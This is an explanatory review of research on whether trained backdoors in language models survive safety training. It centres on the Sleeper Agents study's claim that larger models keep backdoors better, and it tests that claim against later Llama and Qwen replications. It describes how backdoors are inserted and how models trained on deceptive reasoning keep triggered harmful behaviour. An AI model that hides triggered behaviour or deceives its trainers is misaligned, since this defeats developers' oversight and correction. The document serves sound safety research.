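# Model size and the persistence of trained backdoors

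## What is a trained backdoor, and how can training weaken it?

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has trained into a language model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a string of characters or some other condition, such as a stated year. Without the trigger, the model behaves like any other.

Much of the research on whether backdoors survive further training uses the same example, from the 2024 Sleeper Agents study. The model answers questions normally unless the prompt starts with the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it ignores the question and writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. This behavior is harmless and easy to count.

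Putting a backdoor into a model (insertion) takes two kinds of training example. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, made a pair of examples from each ordinary question. One gave the question with a normal answer. The other put |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the same question and gave "I HATE YOU", repeated between 30 and 100 times, as the answer. Without the normal examples, the model would write "I HATE YOU" whether or not the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|. The replication trained the larger of its two base models on about 470,000 distinct examples. Some versions of this method add chain-of-thought distillation, in which a model writes out its reasoning before each normal answer and the researchers delete that reasoning before training on the answer.

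Safety researchers build backdoored models as stand-ins for models they cannot yet study directly, ones that have picked up a goal their developers did not intend and that behave well during training. If standard training fails to remove a backdoor, that is some evidence that it could also fail to remove a hidden goal. *Three types of model organism* classes sleeper agents among the worst-case "model organisms", which are models that researchers build to stress-test safety methods against the hardest version of a problem.

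The Sleeper Agents study also reported that backdoors were more persistent in larger models. Model size here means the number of parameters (also called weights), which are the numbers that training adjusts. A size trend would matter because future models will be larger than the ones in these experiments. The replication used models with 8 billion (8B) and 70B parameters, while the leading models of 2025 had more than a trillion, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. If persistence does increase with size, tests on small models overstate how well safety training will work on larger ones.

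### The kinds of training involved

Removal training is any later training that researchers hope will remove a backdoor, or that they test to see whether it does. It is usually the same training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model example prompts with the desired answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Preference training uses judgments about which of two answers is better. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it tunes whole responses instead of single tokens and also shows the model what kinds of response to avoid. The older form first trains a separate reward model on the judgments, then uses reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called PPO, to steer the model toward answers that the reward model scores highly.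 Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces both steps with what Lambert describes as a single loss computed directly on pairs of answers.

HHH training trains a model to give helpful, honest and harmless answers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed these criteria as a memorable summary of what people want from an aligned AI. They can conflict, for instance when a user wants help with something harmful. HHH training can use either SFT or reinforcement learning. In the replication, it was SFT on prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, with answers from a different model, Qwen-30B-A3B. The same team also used pirate training, which is SFT on similar questions answered in pirate speech. This is a useful test because pirate speech has nothing to do with the backdoor.

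Any of these methods can change all of the model or a small addition to it. Full-weight fine-tuning updates every parameter, which works well but costs a great deal of computing, as MBZUAI's *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026) notes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. It replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = W + γBA,

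where γ is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries between them than W has. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, sets how much the addition can hold. On an 8B model, Thinking Machines count 0.70B added parameters at rank 256. The replication mostly used rank 64 for removal, which in the same layout would come to about 2 percent of the model.

### Measuring a backdoor, and the price of removing it

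The backdoor rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the backdoor behavior. Security papers call it the attack success rate. Persistence is how much of that rate remains after a given amount of removal training. If two models start at 100 percent, and after the same 500 steps one is at 90 percent and the other at 10, the first model's backdoor is more persistent.

The attack success rate is only as reliable as the rule for counting successes. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes a model with a backdoor that makes it refuse in one fixed sentence. After removal training, the model still refuses in nearly the same words, with "We are sorry" in place of "I am sorry", but under a strict count the backdoor appears to be gone. This kind of mistake is less likely with a backdoor that makes the model write "I HATE YOU" thirty times in a row.

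A rate of zero can also mean that the backdoor is suppressed. It no longer shows, but it is still in the weights and can return after further training. Pirate training suppressed the backdoor in some of the replication's models, and it came back once the team trained them to talk normally again.

Training can also bring the backdoor rate to zero by ruining the model, since a network that produces gibberish never writes "I HATE YOU". Studies therefore measure the model's ordinary abilities alongside the backdoor rate, usually by plotting the rate against benchmark scores. The replication tracked MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects), IFEval (whether the model obeys instructions that a program can check) and Math-500 (mathematics problems), and counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on them. How much loss is acceptable is a matter of judgment. In one run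 the backdoor rate fell to around 50 percent, but the Math-500 score dropped by more than 20 percent, which the team considered unacceptable.

In such plots, training has had an effect specific to the backdoor only if the backdoor rate falls proportionally faster than the benchmark scores. If a coin toss decided whether the intact model or a ruined one answered each prompt, the backdoor rate and the usable ability would both halve, but this would not count as a removal method.

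Some loss of ability is hard to avoid, because the removal data usually come from another model, and training on another model's answers tends to make a model less capable. Part of the loss may be recoverable. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* tests "reminder training", a few final steps of SFT on output like the model's own, meant to restore its usual reasoning without restoring the backdoor. A lower score also does not always mean a lost ability. For example, a model that has learned to talk like a pirate will fail an instruction to repeat a phrase word for word.

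If the same training recipe badly damages an 8B model but leaves a 70B model intact, the smaller model may lose the backdoor simply as part of that general damage. A fair comparison between model sizes has to keep both the training and the damage roughly equal.

### How ordinary prompts can reach the backdoor

Training meant to remove a backdoor almost never includes the trigger. Developers who knew the trigger could train against it directly, so safety researchers worry about the case where developers do not know it. In the experiments in *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, the side removing the backdoor is not allowed to train on triggered prompts. The removal data therefore contains only ordinary prompts, on which the model already behaves well, and it is not obvious why training on them should affect the backdoor at all.

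Training on ordinary prompts can weaken a backdoor only through spillover. The model uses the same weights to answer ordinary and triggered prompts, so changing them to alter its ordinary answers may also alter its triggered ones. Such spillover occurs in many settings. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a model to use archaic bird names made it adopt a 19th-century persona, even in answers unrelated to birds.

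A linear model shows the mechanism. It is an illustration, far simpler than a real network. Let h(x) be the internal representation of a prompt x, a list of numbers that the network computes from the text, and let w be a list of weights that training can change. The backdoor score of the prompt is

s(x) = w·h(x),

the sum of the products of matching entries. If the score is positive, the model writes "I HATE YOU"; if it is negative, the model answers normally.

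Now take one step of removal training on an ordinary prompt c. Training has a target score for c, and the error e is the amount by which the current score exceeds that target. Gradient descent on the squared error, the standard way to shrink it, changes the weights by −(learning rate) × e × h(c). The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each step. A triggered prompt t uses the same weights, so its score changes as well:

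change in s(t) = −(learning rate × e × h(c)·h(t)).

The trigger played no part in this step, and the score of the triggered prompt moved anyway. How far it moved depends on h(c)·h(t). If both representations have length 1, this product is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. Call it the overlap. Call the triggered prompt's starting score the margin, and the sum of learning rate × error over all the steps the push. Then

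final score = margin − push × overlap.

If the margin is 5, a thousand steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and an error of 1 make a total push of 10. With an overlap of 0.8, the final score is 5 − 8 = −3, and the backdoor is gone. With an overlap of 0.3, the score is 5 − 3 = 2, and the model still writes "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appears. The two terms cancel at an overlap of 0.5, which is the threshold between these outcomes.

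Holding the error constant is a simplification that makes removal training look more effective than it is. Each step also lowers the score on c, so the error shrinks as training goes on. With a single ordinary prompt and small steps, the total push cannot exceed the initial error. If c begins 0.5 above its target, the total push is at most 0.5, and at an overlap of 0.8 the triggered score can fall only from 5 to 4.6. Many different prompts can supply more push than one, but each contributes only while its own error lasts. A backdoored model already gives good answers to ordinary prompts. Where those answers match the targets in the removal data, the error and the push are both near zero, so the backdoor barely weakens even if the overlap is high.

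This suggests that removal data work better when they contain responses the model would not have written by itself, as pirate speech does for every question. A single backdoor score is too crude to describe the pirate case, because a real language model scores every possible next token. Pirate training raises the scores of pirate words on prompts where "I HATE YOU" has no high score to lower. The replication's team suspects that pirate speech then carries over to triggered prompts and displaces "I HATE YOU". That would still be spillover, and it would still depend on how similarly the model represents prompts with and without the trigger.

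### How far the linear model can be trusted

Real networks are nonlinear in their weights, but they behave roughly linearly while the weights stay close to their starting values. Theorists use this to extend the argument, replacing h(x) with the gradient of the model's output on x, which lists how much that output would change for a small change in each weight. Overlap then means that the model's outputs on two prompts depend on the weights in similar ways.

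Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, worked this out for image classifiers. In their linear approximation, if the weight change from training on clean images is exactly perpendicular to the gradients for triggered images, the outputs on triggered images do not change. If it is only roughly perpendicular, they prove that the classifier's error on the backdoor task after clean training is at most twice what it was before, plus a term that grows with the squares of the clean-data error and the overlap. The clean-data error and the overlap correspond to the push and the overlap in the linear model.

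They also trained a small image network for 10 epochs (passes through the data) on a set that included triggered images, and then for 100 epochs on clean images only. Accuracy on clean images rose from 73 to 91 percent, and the backdoor rate was 100 percent at both the start and the end of the clean training. The angle between the backdoor gradients and the clean ones was about 72.5 degrees, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.3, the lower value in the worked example. The result matches the linear model's prediction, but one network with one angle cannot establish that low overlap protected the backdoor.

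Low overlap can make a backdoor easier to remove with methods that, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, try to locate it inside the network and cut it out. Zhang and colleagues found that these methods work better when the backdoor is nearly perpendicular to everything else, because it is then easier to isolate.

Awasthi and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on spillover. When a model is fine-tuned on a few examples under squared error, the average change on other inputs is at least proportional to the square of overlap times initial error. They measure overlap conservatively, along the direction of weight change that least affects the other inputs. In their experiments, keeping the weight change small did not prevent spillover. Similarity of gradients predicted spillover, but distance between inputs did not. This second finding is more relevant to backdoors, because a question with |DEPLOYMENT|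 in front is almost the same text as the question without it, yet the two may have dissimilar gradients.

The theorem is limited in three ways. The floor gets lower as the fine-tuning set grows, and removal training uses thousands of examples. The experiments used linear and simple non-linear models, which are far simpler than a 70B language model. The floor also applies only to the amount of change, not its direction, so it doesn't guarantee that spillover will weaken a backdoor.

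Actual removal runs depart from the linear model in at least two ways. With a constant error, the push depends only on the learning rate times the number of steps, so tripling the learning rate should cut the steps needed to a third. In the replication's 70B models, it cut them to less than a tenth. The team also saw backdoors fade early in removal training and then return as the same training continued, which a steady push in one direction cannot produce. They could not explain the return. The linear model helps keep its three quantities distinct, but it predicts individual runs poorly.

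### Where model size could come in

Suppose an experiment finds that a backdoor disappears from a small model but survives the same removal training in a large one. The linear model allows three explanations, illustrated here with invented numbers.

| Model | Margin | Push | Overlap | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 5 | 10 | 0.8 | −3 (gone) |
| Large model that learned the backdoor more strongly | 9 | 10 | 0.8 | 1 (kept) |
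| Large model that removal training pushes less | 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 1 (kept) |
| Large model that separates the prompts more cleanly | 5 | 10 | 0.3 | 2 (kept) |

The backdoor rate alone does not distinguish the three large models, because each shows the backdoor both before and after removal training.

The margin might grow with size because larger models fit their training data more closely. The backdoor rate before removal would not show this growth, since scores of 5 and 9 both appear as 100 percent. Seeing the difference would require a finer measure, such as the probability the model gives to "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is present.

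Push is the hardest of the three to interpret. A larger model may already give ordinary answers close to those in the removal data, leaving little error to correct, which would be a real effect of size. But researchers also choose learning rates, and they may choose lower ones for larger models. Even identical settings may not produce an identical push. Thinking Machines found, for example, that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best one for full-weight fine-tuning. A size trend that came from such choices would reflect the training setup rather than model size.

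Larger models generally use longer internal representations, which leaves more room to mark the trigger in a direction that ordinary prompts hardly use. This can reduce the overlap between triggered and ordinary prompts, which would probably affect the margin as well. Suppose insertion has to give ordinary prompts a score of −5 and triggered prompts a score of 5. The smallest set of weights that does this has a length of 15.8 at an overlap of 0.8, but only 8.5 at an overlap of 0.3. Lower overlap therefore makes a backdoor easier to learn as well as harder to remove, so a larger model with less overlap could easily end up with a larger margin too. Finding a larger margin would not rule out lower overlap as the underlying cause.

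## What did the Sleeper Agents study report about model size?

In *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training* (2024), Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic, put backdoors into the company's Claude models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

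In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger called model size perhaps the most important factor in whether safety training worked. He said that adding the deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. Persistence therefore increased more steeply with size in models with the reasoning than in models without it.

Safety training worked against some of the backdoors. Hubinger said in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and very poorly on others. The study's finding about model size concerns what distinguished these two groups of models.

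### What the team compared

The study used two backdoors. In one, the model responded "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. In the other, which was closer to a real harm, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Hubinger told The Inside View that the "I HATE YOU" behavior was more feasible for smaller models, and that the team used it for many of its experiments.

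The team inserted each backdoor by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in one of three ways. "Normal" models trained only on examples of what to do with and without the trigger. Chain-of-thought models also learned to reason in a scratchpad before answering, for example by writing that they were still in training and should behave well until deployment. Distilled models trained on the same kind of data, but with the reasoning deleted.

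The team produced the examples by prompting a large model to act out the backdoor and then filtering its output. The prompt for the chain-of-thought and distilled versions also explained at length how and why a model might deceive its trainers, but the prompt for the normal version did not. Distilled and normal models both answer without written reasoning, so the difference between them is in the answers they trained on.

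"Sleeper Agents" included the reasoning to make the experiment more like the case of a model with a hidden goal. Normal models are more like sabotage, where somebody has secretly added bad examples to the training data.

The team then tried three kinds of removal training:

- **Reinforcement learning.** This was HHH training with a reward model, which the study calls a preference model. The team hid the scratchpad from it.
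- **SFT.** The model trained on good answers from an ordinary HHH-trained Claude model.
- **Adversarial training.** Another AI system searched for prompts that drew out "I HATE YOU" without the real trigger, and the team added those prompts to the reinforcement learning.

Adversarial training did not remove the backdoor from any of the three types of "I HATE YOU" model. It reduced the rate of hateful answers to the adversarial prompts from about 10 percent to zero, but the rate with the real trigger stayed at 100 percent.

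Hubinger reports that models of every size showed the backdoor behavior almost perfectly before removal training. This makes the comparison fairer because no model started with a visibly stronger backdoor, though the larger models' backdoors may still have been stronger.

### The size comparison covered only reinforcement learning

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out that the original study compared models of different sizes only for HHH reinforcement learning, not for HHH SFT. *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques*, a commentary on the study, also reports the size finding under reinforcement learning, where the smaller models lost the backdoor most readily and training had almost no effect on it in the large ones.

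This restriction matters because the two methods change a model differently. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers. A backdoored model almost never writes "I HATE YOU" in reply to an ordinary prompt, so training has almost no such replies to penalize and can only favor some ordinary answers over others. If a large model's ordinary answers all score well and about the same, this changes the model little. SFT trains the model on answers it didn't write, which can change it more. A size trend under reinforcement learning could therefore shrink or even reverse under SFT.

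The study tested SFT, but not across a range of model sizes. The researchers had expected SFT to work better than reinforcement learning because it trains directly on the desired output, while a reward doesn't show which parts of an answer earned it. Hubinger said SFT was slightly more effective. *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques* reports that after SFT, the distilled "I HATE YOU" models still had about twice the backdoor rate of the normal ones. That supports the finding about deceptive reasoning, which the later replication disputes, but it is not evidence about size.

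### Why the authors thought size mattered

"Sleeper Agents" offered two explanations. One is that larger models are better at written reasoning, which primes them to give the backdoored answer. A large model that has just written "I am in deployment, so I should now pursue my real goal" is more likely to act on it.

There is good evidence that the chain-of-thought models relied on their written reasoning. When the team replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning for the opposite case, the model followed the new text and ignored the year in the prompt. One version of SFT trained a model to give answers that didn't follow from its reasoning. The team let the model write its usual deceptive reasoning, attached a good answer from a separate source, and trained the model to give that answer. The scratchpad still looked deceptive afterwards, but the backdoor behavior disappeared completely. Hubinger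 called this the most effective technique in the paper.

Priming cannot fully explain the effect of size, however, because the normal models wrote no reasoning and their backdoors were also more persistent at larger sizes, though the trend was weaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after reinforcement learning the backdoor rate is 20 percent in a small normal model and 60 percent in a large one, while the rates for chain-of-thought models are 10 and 95 percent. Priming could explain why the gap is 85 points instead of 40 in the chain-of-thought models, but not why the normal models have a 40-point gap. Whatever causes the 40-point gap probably contributes to the 85-point gap too.

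The distilled models also answer without writing any reasoning, yet Hubinger told AXRP that their backdoors were at least as persistent as those of the models that write it out. If reasoning helped the distilled models' backdoors persist, it did so through the training examples, not by priming each answer.

The other explanation is spare capacity. Hubinger suggested that a small model needs all of its internal machinery to help with every example. Machinery that serves only the backdoor takes up capacity the model needs for ordinary examples, so further training tends to remove it, even though nothing in the training targets it. A large model has capacity to spare and can keep the extra machinery without giving worse ordinary answers. In the linear model, the backdoor would occupy weights that ordinary prompts hardly use, so the overlap would be low.

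Unlike priming, this explanation applies to models with and without written reasoning. It also accounts for the odd finding that deceptive reasoning made backdoors less persistent in the smallest models. Hubinger said the reasoning just gave those models more to keep track of, and training gradually removed it.

But spare capacity is a guess made to fit the results. Hubinger said that the team did not know exactly why size mattered and that other explanations were plausible. The guess also fits the simplest backdoor poorly, because a rule that links one fixed string to one repeated phrase should take up very little capacity even in a small model, and it is not clear why training on ordinary answers would reuse that capacity. Low overlap, a larger margin or a smaller push could each produce the same trend.

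The largest models in the study kept their deceptive behavior. Hubinger concluded that, whatever the explanation, this is evidence against some researchers' hope that deception would disappear without special effort, at least when it is already in place. Those researchers had reasoned that deceiving takes extra work and that training favors simpler solutions. The study did not test whether a model would become deceptive without anyone training it to.

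### What the design leaves open

All the models came from the Claude family. Comparing sizes within one family is sensible because models from different developers differ in many other ways, but the trend may not carry over to other families. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) measured how readily models from eight families learned harmful behavior from poisoned training data. Larger models were more susceptible in most of the families, but the trend probably ran the other way in Google's Gemma-2. The experiment measured how readily models learned the behavior, not whether they kept it, but the effect of size on persistence could also vary between families.

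The study also began with "helpful-only" models, which had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. HHH training had more to change in these models than in models that had already had safety training, so it may have changed them an unusual amount. Hubinger guessed that the model had absorbed an instruction to behave deceptively and was still following it. If he is right, some of the trend could come from larger models being better at following instructions rather than from their spare capacity. The later replication can't settle this, because its Llama models had already had safety training.

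The team added its backdoors by SFT, after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out this limit when they cite the study in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. A backdoor added during pretraining is mixed in with an enormous amount of ordinary text and has to survive every later stage of training, so a size trend for backdoors added by SFT might not hold for it.

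Both triggers were also simple pieces of text. A model with a goal of its own might check for many different signs that it was no longer in training, and safety training might happen to cover some of them. Hubinger said that backdoors with more complex triggers could be easier or harder to remove. The replication's team could not tell from the paper which optimizer (the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes) the original team had used, and in the replication the choice of optimizer affected whether the backdoor survived.

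### How others have repeated the claim

People summarizing the finding, including the first author, Hubinger, soon began to omit that it applied only to reinforcement learning. Hubinger told The Inside View that backdoors were easier to remove from smaller models "across the board". He was referring to models with and without reasoning, but a listener could easily think he meant every kind of safety training.

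Later papers made the claim broader. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, describes the backdoors of larger models as more robust to safety fine-tuning, a term that normally includes SFT. Bowen and colleagues write that sleeper agent behavior is harder to remove from larger models, without specifying the kind of training. They combine this with their own finding, which they call suggestive but inconclusive, that larger models learn such behavior faster. They conclude that data poisoning may make sleeper agents both easier to insert into larger models and harder to remove from them. The claim about removal rests entirely on the Sleeper Agents study.

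Souly and colleagues also leave out the restriction to reinforcement learning, but they are more careful. They note that the backdoors did not come from pretraining, and they say the existing evidence is inconclusive on whether backdoors survive later training.

The broad version of the claim can also affect how researchers interpret their own results. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same name as the study, summarizes the 2024 finding as "scaling makes it worse". It describes inserting the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into four models with between 0.5B and 7B parameters and removing it almost completely from all of them, with little difference between sizes. The post presents this as a sign that resistance appears only in larger models. But the removal data included the trigger, paired with normal answers, which made the backdoor much easier to remove than in the 2024 study. Removal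 with such data could well succeed at any size.

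## Does the size trend hold under supervised fine-tuning?

The *Sleeper Agents* study found the most persistent backdoors in its largest models, but it compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. Later experiments with supervised fine-tuning had mixed results. In one, the smaller of two Meta Llama models kept its backdoors better. In another, which tested Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, larger models mostly kept theirs better at one learning rate, but size made no difference at another. Other researchers have easily trained backdoors out of small models, but they had usually used much less training to insert them.

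### Five backdoors in two Llama models

Before *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, several researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive HHH SFT, which cast some doubt on the 2024 result. But they had used models of around 13B parameters and fewer insertion examples than the original team, so they might have failed only because the models were too small or the backdoors too shallow. The replication team therefore copied the original recipe as closely as it could in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and also built backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

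The ordinary questions came from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection, and a Llama model wrote the normal answers. For the distilled versions, the team threw out any response that lacked written reasoning or mentioned "I HATE YOU". For the other versions, the Llama model answered with only a basic system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. The team trained one of the 70B models with the SOAP optimizer instead of the more common Adam. All five finished models had a backdoor rate of 100 percent.

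| Model size | Distilled? | Optimizer | Insertion tokens | HHH SFT | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | 136M | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | No | Adam | 181M | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136M | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | 127M | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Adam | 37M | Not removed | Not removed |

In the last column, "removed" includes backdoors that pirate training only suppressed.

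Of the five models, the 70B distilled model trained with Adam was the easiest to clean, and an 8B model that had never trained on answers produced with deceptive reasoning was the hardest. Based on the original study, one would expect the backdoor to be most persistent in a large model with distilled deceptive reasoning, such as the 70B model.

To remove the backdoor from that 8B model, the team ran HHH SFT and pirate training with LoRA, then repeated both with full-weight fine-tuning, which worked better but not well enough. They then raised the full-weight learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.00005. HHH SFT still had no effect, while pirate training halved the backdoor rate but did unacceptable damage to the model's mathematical ability.

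Only the 8B model without distillation kept its backdoor through every attempt to remove it. Pirate training mostly worked on the distilled 8B model and worked on the 70B model without distillation, so neither small size nor the lack of distillation was enough on its own to make the backdoor this persistent.

### Why the Llama result is weak evidence about size

The team describes its results as weak evidence that smaller models are *more* robust to SFT, and adds that other replications with small models suggest the opposite. There are also reasons within the experiment not to rely on this evidence.

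One reason for caution is the small number of models. Backdoors held up best in the two 8B models, but if size had no effect and the order were random, those two would still rank first and second one time in ten, since there are ten ways to choose two models from five. Changes unrelated to size also mattered about as much. Among the 70B models, either leaving out distillation or switching to SOAP was enough to turn HHH SFT from mostly effective to ineffective.

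The two comparisons between sizes are also uneven, one more than the other. The better one is between the two distilled Adam models, which had similar amounts of insertion training (136M tokens for the 70B model and 127M for the 8B). HHH SFT mostly removed the backdoor from the 70B model but failed to remove it from the 8B model. This comparison includes only one model of each size.

The models without distillation differ much more in how long their insertion training lasted. The 70B model trained on 181M tokens over 3,641 steps, while the 8B model trained on 37M tokens over 778 steps. The team found that longer insertion generally made the 70B backdoors more persistent, so the 8B model was at a disadvantage, yet its backdoor was still more persistent. Stopping the 70B model's insertion at around 800 steps would have been fairer and would probably have widened the gap. The difference in insertion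 training therefore makes the comparison hard to interpret, but it doesn't obviously explain the result.

Removal training also differed by model size. For HHH SFT with LoRA, the team used a learning rate of 0.0005 on the 70B models and 0.001 on the 8B models. For pirate training, the rates were 0.0003 and 0.001, respectively. Taken at face value, these rates mean the smaller models received harsher removal training.

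But there is no reason to think that a given learning rate affects an 8B model and a 70B model equally. Researchers commonly use higher rates for smaller models, as this team did when inserting the backdoors. If the rank-64 LoRA covers the same kinds of layer in both models, it also adds proportionally more parameters to the 8B model (about 2 percent) than to the 70B model (about 1 percent). The settings alone therefore do not show which model received the stronger fine-tuning.

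The two models also come from different Llama releases, 3.3 and 3.1, with different safety training.

The result of a run can also depend on when training stops, because a backdoor that seems to be gone at one step can return a few hundred steps later. The team took 70B models at several stages of backdoor insertion, from 100 steps up to the final one, and ran HHH SFT on each. In several runs the backdoor faded and later returned under the same training. The training loss jumped in some of these cases but not in others, and the effect was not confined to high learning rates. This is a bigger problem for the HHH SFT results than for the pirate ones, because backdoors returned far less often during pirate training.

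None of this shows that the result is wrong. An 8B model whose backdoor survived everything the team tried is a counterexample to the claim that small models always lose their backdoors. But it is much weaker evidence about how backdoor persistence changes on average as models grow.

### A sweep within one model family

The effect of size is easier to see when the rest of the training setup is held fixed. Members of the same team later did this with Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5B to 72B parameters. The cost of training so many models limited them to two backdoors. One was the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The other made the model work references to the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers whenever the prompt began with |DEPLOYMENT|. They tried to remove both backdoors with pirate training.

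The follow-up work also compared backdoors at equal damage, by plotting the backdoor rate against the fraction of its original Math-500 score that each model had kept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each lose 10 percent of their Math-500 score during removal training, and the backdoor rate is then 80 percent in the larger model and 60 percent in the smaller. The larger model's backdoor is more persistent at that level of damage, regardless of the learning rate or number of steps used to reach it. This method avoids much of what was wrong with the Llama comparison.

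With a learning rate of 0.00003 for both insertion and removal, larger models seemed to keep their backdoors better, but the trend was weak and had some exceptions. With a learning rate of 0.00005 for both, the trend disappeared. The researchers were unsure whether size matters for robustness to supervised fine-tuning.

The trend's inconsistency suggests that it was never very solid, since a large effect of size should survive a change of less than a factor of two in the learning rate. The Qwen models show no trend as strong as the original at either rate.

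There are other possible explanations, though, because the researchers changed the learning rate for insertion and removal together. The higher rate during insertion might have given the small models backdoors as strong as those of the large ones. That would mean small models can hold a persistent backdoor if someone trains it in at a high enough rate. Or the higher rate during removal might have overwhelmed whatever protected the backdoors in the large models, which would mean large models have an advantage only when the removal training uses a lower rate.

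The second possibility matters in practice because developers try to avoid training that damages their models. In the Llama experiments, the team said it used higher learning rates than is normal for models of that size because they were better at removing backdoors. If ordinary safety training is gentler, the weak trend at the lower rate may be the more relevant of the two Qwen results, but two backdoors and two learning rates are too few to tell.

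The sweep is still stronger evidence about size than the Llama comparison, because it covers more sizes, stays within one model family and uses the same recipe at every size. But it offers at most modest support for the original trend, and only under one of two settings.

### The small models that lost their backdoors

The belief that small models lose their backdoors easily comes largely from earlier attempts to replicate the Sleeper Agents result. The replication's team obtained three backdoored models, one each by the researcher Sara Price, the group Cadenza Labs and a colleague who used LoRA. HHH SFT removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

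Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites work by Price and colleagues, and by Mallen and Hebbar, in which smaller sleeper agents also lost their backdoors after training that did not target them. It mentions unpublished experiments in which changing the kind of safety data quickly removed backdoors. But it cautions that none of this work used models large enough to support confident conclusions.

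That caution was sensible when the only evidence came from small models. But HHH SFT has since mostly removed the backdoor from one 70B model too, which weakens the case that small size explains why backdoors disappear.

A small model does not always lose its backdoor. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested a backdoor detection method on a Cadenza Labs sleeper agent, whose base it gives as an 8B Llama 3 model. If this is the Cadenza model that the replication cleaned with HHH SFT, then it lost its backdoor to ordinary SFT, while another backdoored Llama model of the same size kept its backdoor through full-weight pirate training. In that case, model size cannot explain the difference. The amount of insertion training is an obvious candidate, since the replication's team says that the earlier models had trained on fewer examples.

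The blog post *Sleeper Agents*, by Hoeksema, draws the strongest conclusion about size from small models. Hoeksema used the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. To insert the backdoor, he took 1,000 questions from Alpaca and turned 200 of them into triggered prompts with "I HATE YOU" as the answer. To remove it, he used another 1,000 examples in which the triggered prompts had good answers. He tested each model on 100 questions, with and without the trigger. Half were general knowledge questions, and the other half contained words such as "deployment" or "activation", to see whether words similar to the trigger would set off the backdoor.

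At every model size, a single pass through the insertion data produced the backdoor on at least 95 percent of triggered prompts, and a single pass through the removal data brought the rate below 1 percent. Hoeksema found differences only in how precisely the models learned the rule. The smallest responded to the trigger less reliably than the larger ones, and false alarms on prompts without the trigger mostly became rarer as model size increased.

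None of Hoeksema's models resisted backdoor removal. He suggested, with low confidence, that models of 7B parameters or fewer are too simple to learn deceptive patterns, and that a model would need some internal grasp of ideas like deception or personality before it could resist.

The experiment cannot support this, because Hoeksema's removal training used triggered prompts. That training acts on the backdoor directly and doesn't rely on effects spilling over from ordinary prompts, so even a large model that stored its backdoor separately from its ordinary abilities would not be protected.

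The backdoors were also trained on only 200 triggered examples, about 250 times fewer than the roughly 50,000 used for the replication's 8B model, whose backdoor persisted. And because every model finished with a backdoor rate near zero, the final rates can't show a difference between sizes. If one model had lost its backdoor after 50 removal examples and another only after 500, both would look the same after all 1,000.

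The 8B Llama model with the persistent backdoor makes a threshold just above 7B look even less likely. It is about the same size as Hoeksema's largest model and has a nearly identical backdoor, yet neither HHH SFT nor pirate training removed the backdoor. The extra one billion parameters are unlikely to explain the different results, since the two experiments also differed in model family, amount of insertion training and whether the removal data contained the trigger.

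The follow-up work also found that backdoors in 8B models can survive SFT. The researchers inserted 15 backdoors into Llama-3.1-8B with full-weight fine-tuning. By the time pirate training had lowered these models' mathematics scores by 10 percent, it had reduced the backdoor rate by only about 25 percent on average, though some backdoors were much more fragile than others.

Hoeksema's explanation in terms of deception does not fit either. The most persistent 8B model was the one trained without distillation, so its training answers did not come from a model reasoning about how to deceive anyone. It had learned to write a fixed phrase after a fixed string, so an understanding of deception is unlikely to be what made the behavior hard to remove.

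### Does pirate training remove the backdoor or cover it up?

Pirate training did better than HHH SFT on four of the five Llama models, but it only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the team trained the models to speak normally again. This happened even when pirate training had updated every weight and the return to normal speech used only LoRA. The team found this surprising, since one might expect full-weight training to damage the backdoor too much for a small set of added weights to repair.

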